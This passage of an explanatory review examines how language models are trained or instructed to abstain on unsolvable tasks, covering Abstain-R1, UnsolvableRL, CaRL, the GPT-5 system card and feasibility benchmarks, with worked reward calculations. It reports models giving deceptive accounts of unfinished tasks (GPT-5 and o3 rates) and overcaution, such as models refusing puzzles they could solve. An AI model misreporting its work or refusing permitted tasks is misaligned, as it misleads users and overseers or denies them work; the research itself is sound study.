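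Abstain-R1 also improved most on familiar material. Its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points in a test drawn largely from the same sources as its worked examples, but by only 9 to 10 points in two other tests. In one of those two, the untrained model already refused 82% of the unanswerable questions, which left little room for improvement.

Liu and colleagues' scoring method would expose these shortcuts. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs.

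### When fewer tasks are unsolvable than in training

Even a model that recognises unsolvable problems for the right reasons may have learned to require the wrong amount of evidence before quitting. In Peng and colleagues' training set, the odds that a problem is solvable start at 348 to 289, or 1.2. If q is 0.5, the model should answer "unsolvable" once the odds fall below 1, so it needs only weak evidence, enough to multiply the odds by about 0.83.

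Suppose the model learns to answer "unsolvable" at exactly that strength of evidence, and then takes a job where one problem in twenty is unsolvable. The odds now start at 19, and the same evidence brings them down only to about 16. The problem is still 94% likely to be solvable. By the standard of the training reward:

- answering "unsolvable" earns 1 − 1.5 × 0.94 = −0.41 on average
- an attempt earns 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47

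If each failed attempt halved the odds that a problem was solvable, one failure would be enough to justify quitting in training, but the model would need five on the job. The model can also persist too long. If 80% of the problems on the job were unsolvable, it would keep attempting some that had only a 17% chance of being solvable.

A user who knew the true share of unsolvable tasks could easily correct a model that reported a probability, by multiplying the odds by 16, but would have no number to adjust if the model only answered "unsolvable". Cut-offs set outside the model can also fail in new settings, as Liang and colleagues found when they used their StopLoss monitor on longer tasks.

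### From one question to a long task

In UnsolvableRL, the model either gives a solution or reports that the problem is unsolvable. An agent on a long task can try a solution, see it fail and then report, which changes what it learns from the reward.

Suppose the programmer earns 1 for a repair, 1 for correctly reporting that the bug can't be repaired, and −0.5 for reporting this wrongly. Attempts are free. If she reports now, she earns 1 − 1.5π on average, where π is her posterior that the bug is repairable. If she makes one more attempt and then reports, she earns

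1 − 1.5π + 1.5πq

This is always more, so she should use every attempt and report only at the end. The payment for a correct report gives her a reason to be honest but doesn't affect when she stops, because an unrepairable bug will still be unrepairable later.

She will stop earlier only if each attempt carries a penalty. If that penalty is c, she should continue while 1.5πq > c. With p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and c = 0.05, she quits after ten failures. With the same c but no reward or penalty for reporting, she would quit after seven. She waits longer when reports are scored because a wrong one loses her 0.5.

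Neither UnsolvableRL nor Abstain-R1 penalized long answers. Answers grew longer during UnsolvableRL training, as the calculation would suggest, but shorter during Abstain-R1 training. It is often clear from the question itself that a value is missing, so Abstain-R1 may have had little to gain from further work.

CaRL's reports are closer to what an agent needs, because they follow the model's own failed reasoning and pass on partial progress. CaRL also shortened the smaller model's answers by 16% on competition mathematics and 25% on hard science questions, while the model's accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on each. But CaRL's edited attempts keep all the reasoning up to the final answer, so they mainly teach the model how to end a failed attempt. To teach an agent to stop sooner, developers could cut failed runs off earlier and add a report there, but they would need to know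 whether each run could still have succeeded from that point.

OpenAI has used rewards of this kind on longer work. According to the GPT-5 system card, the company gave the reasoning version of the model tasks it couldn't fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks that were too large or needed hardware the model couldn't reach. In others, browsing tools were broken or part of the user's request was missing. In tests, the model gave deceptive answers on 17% of the coding tasks, compared with 47% for OpenAI's earlier o3. On the tasks with broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

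This training may explain why GPT-5 so often used the option to stop and ask for a human in *ImpossibleBench*, but the comparison with o3 can't isolate the training's effect because the two models differ in many other ways. None of the tests measured how often GPT-5 gave up on tasks it could have completed. Many of the obstacles can also be identified from a single error message. It is harder to infer from ten ordinary failures that a task is probably unsolvable, and practice with broken tools may not help much with that.

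### Training compared with instructions

Developers can also tell a model to stop when a task can't be done. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested how well this works on 1,036 tasks they had made unsolvable. They ran three strong models on the original tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and took those tools away. People who checked a sample of the resulting tasks agreed that 94% were impossible.

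The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to answer "STOP" if it wasn't. Depending on the model, they still went ahead with 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, but it also completed fewer of the original tasks than most of the others, so it may have been too cautious. The rates were highest on customer-service tasks that took several turns, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead 99.1% of the time. These tasks should have been fairly easy to judge, because the model could see its list of tools before it began.

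Having one model plan the work and another carry it out helped more than the instruction had, reducing the average rate of going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%. Cheng and colleagues also found that turning on a model's reasoning mode consistently helped.

Instructions had uneven effects on Countdown too. Guan and colleagues encouraged five models to admit when a puzzle was too hard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never did, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model began to refuse. Among the puzzles it usually got wrong, Qwen3-32B refused nearly all of the easy ones but only about 30% of the hard ones. It also refused about 10% of the hard puzzles it could usually solve. The instruction made it more cautious but not much better at judging which puzzles it could solve.

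In the Abstain-R1 experiments, putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. The trained model refused 68.1%. So the model already had much of the ability, and a large part of the training's effect was to make it use that ability. Training did give a better balance, with more right answers and fewer false refusals.

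A developer who expects the share of unsolvable tasks to change might prefer instructions to training, since rewriting a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. The prompt could state the current share, though these experiments didn't test whether a model would use that number correctly.
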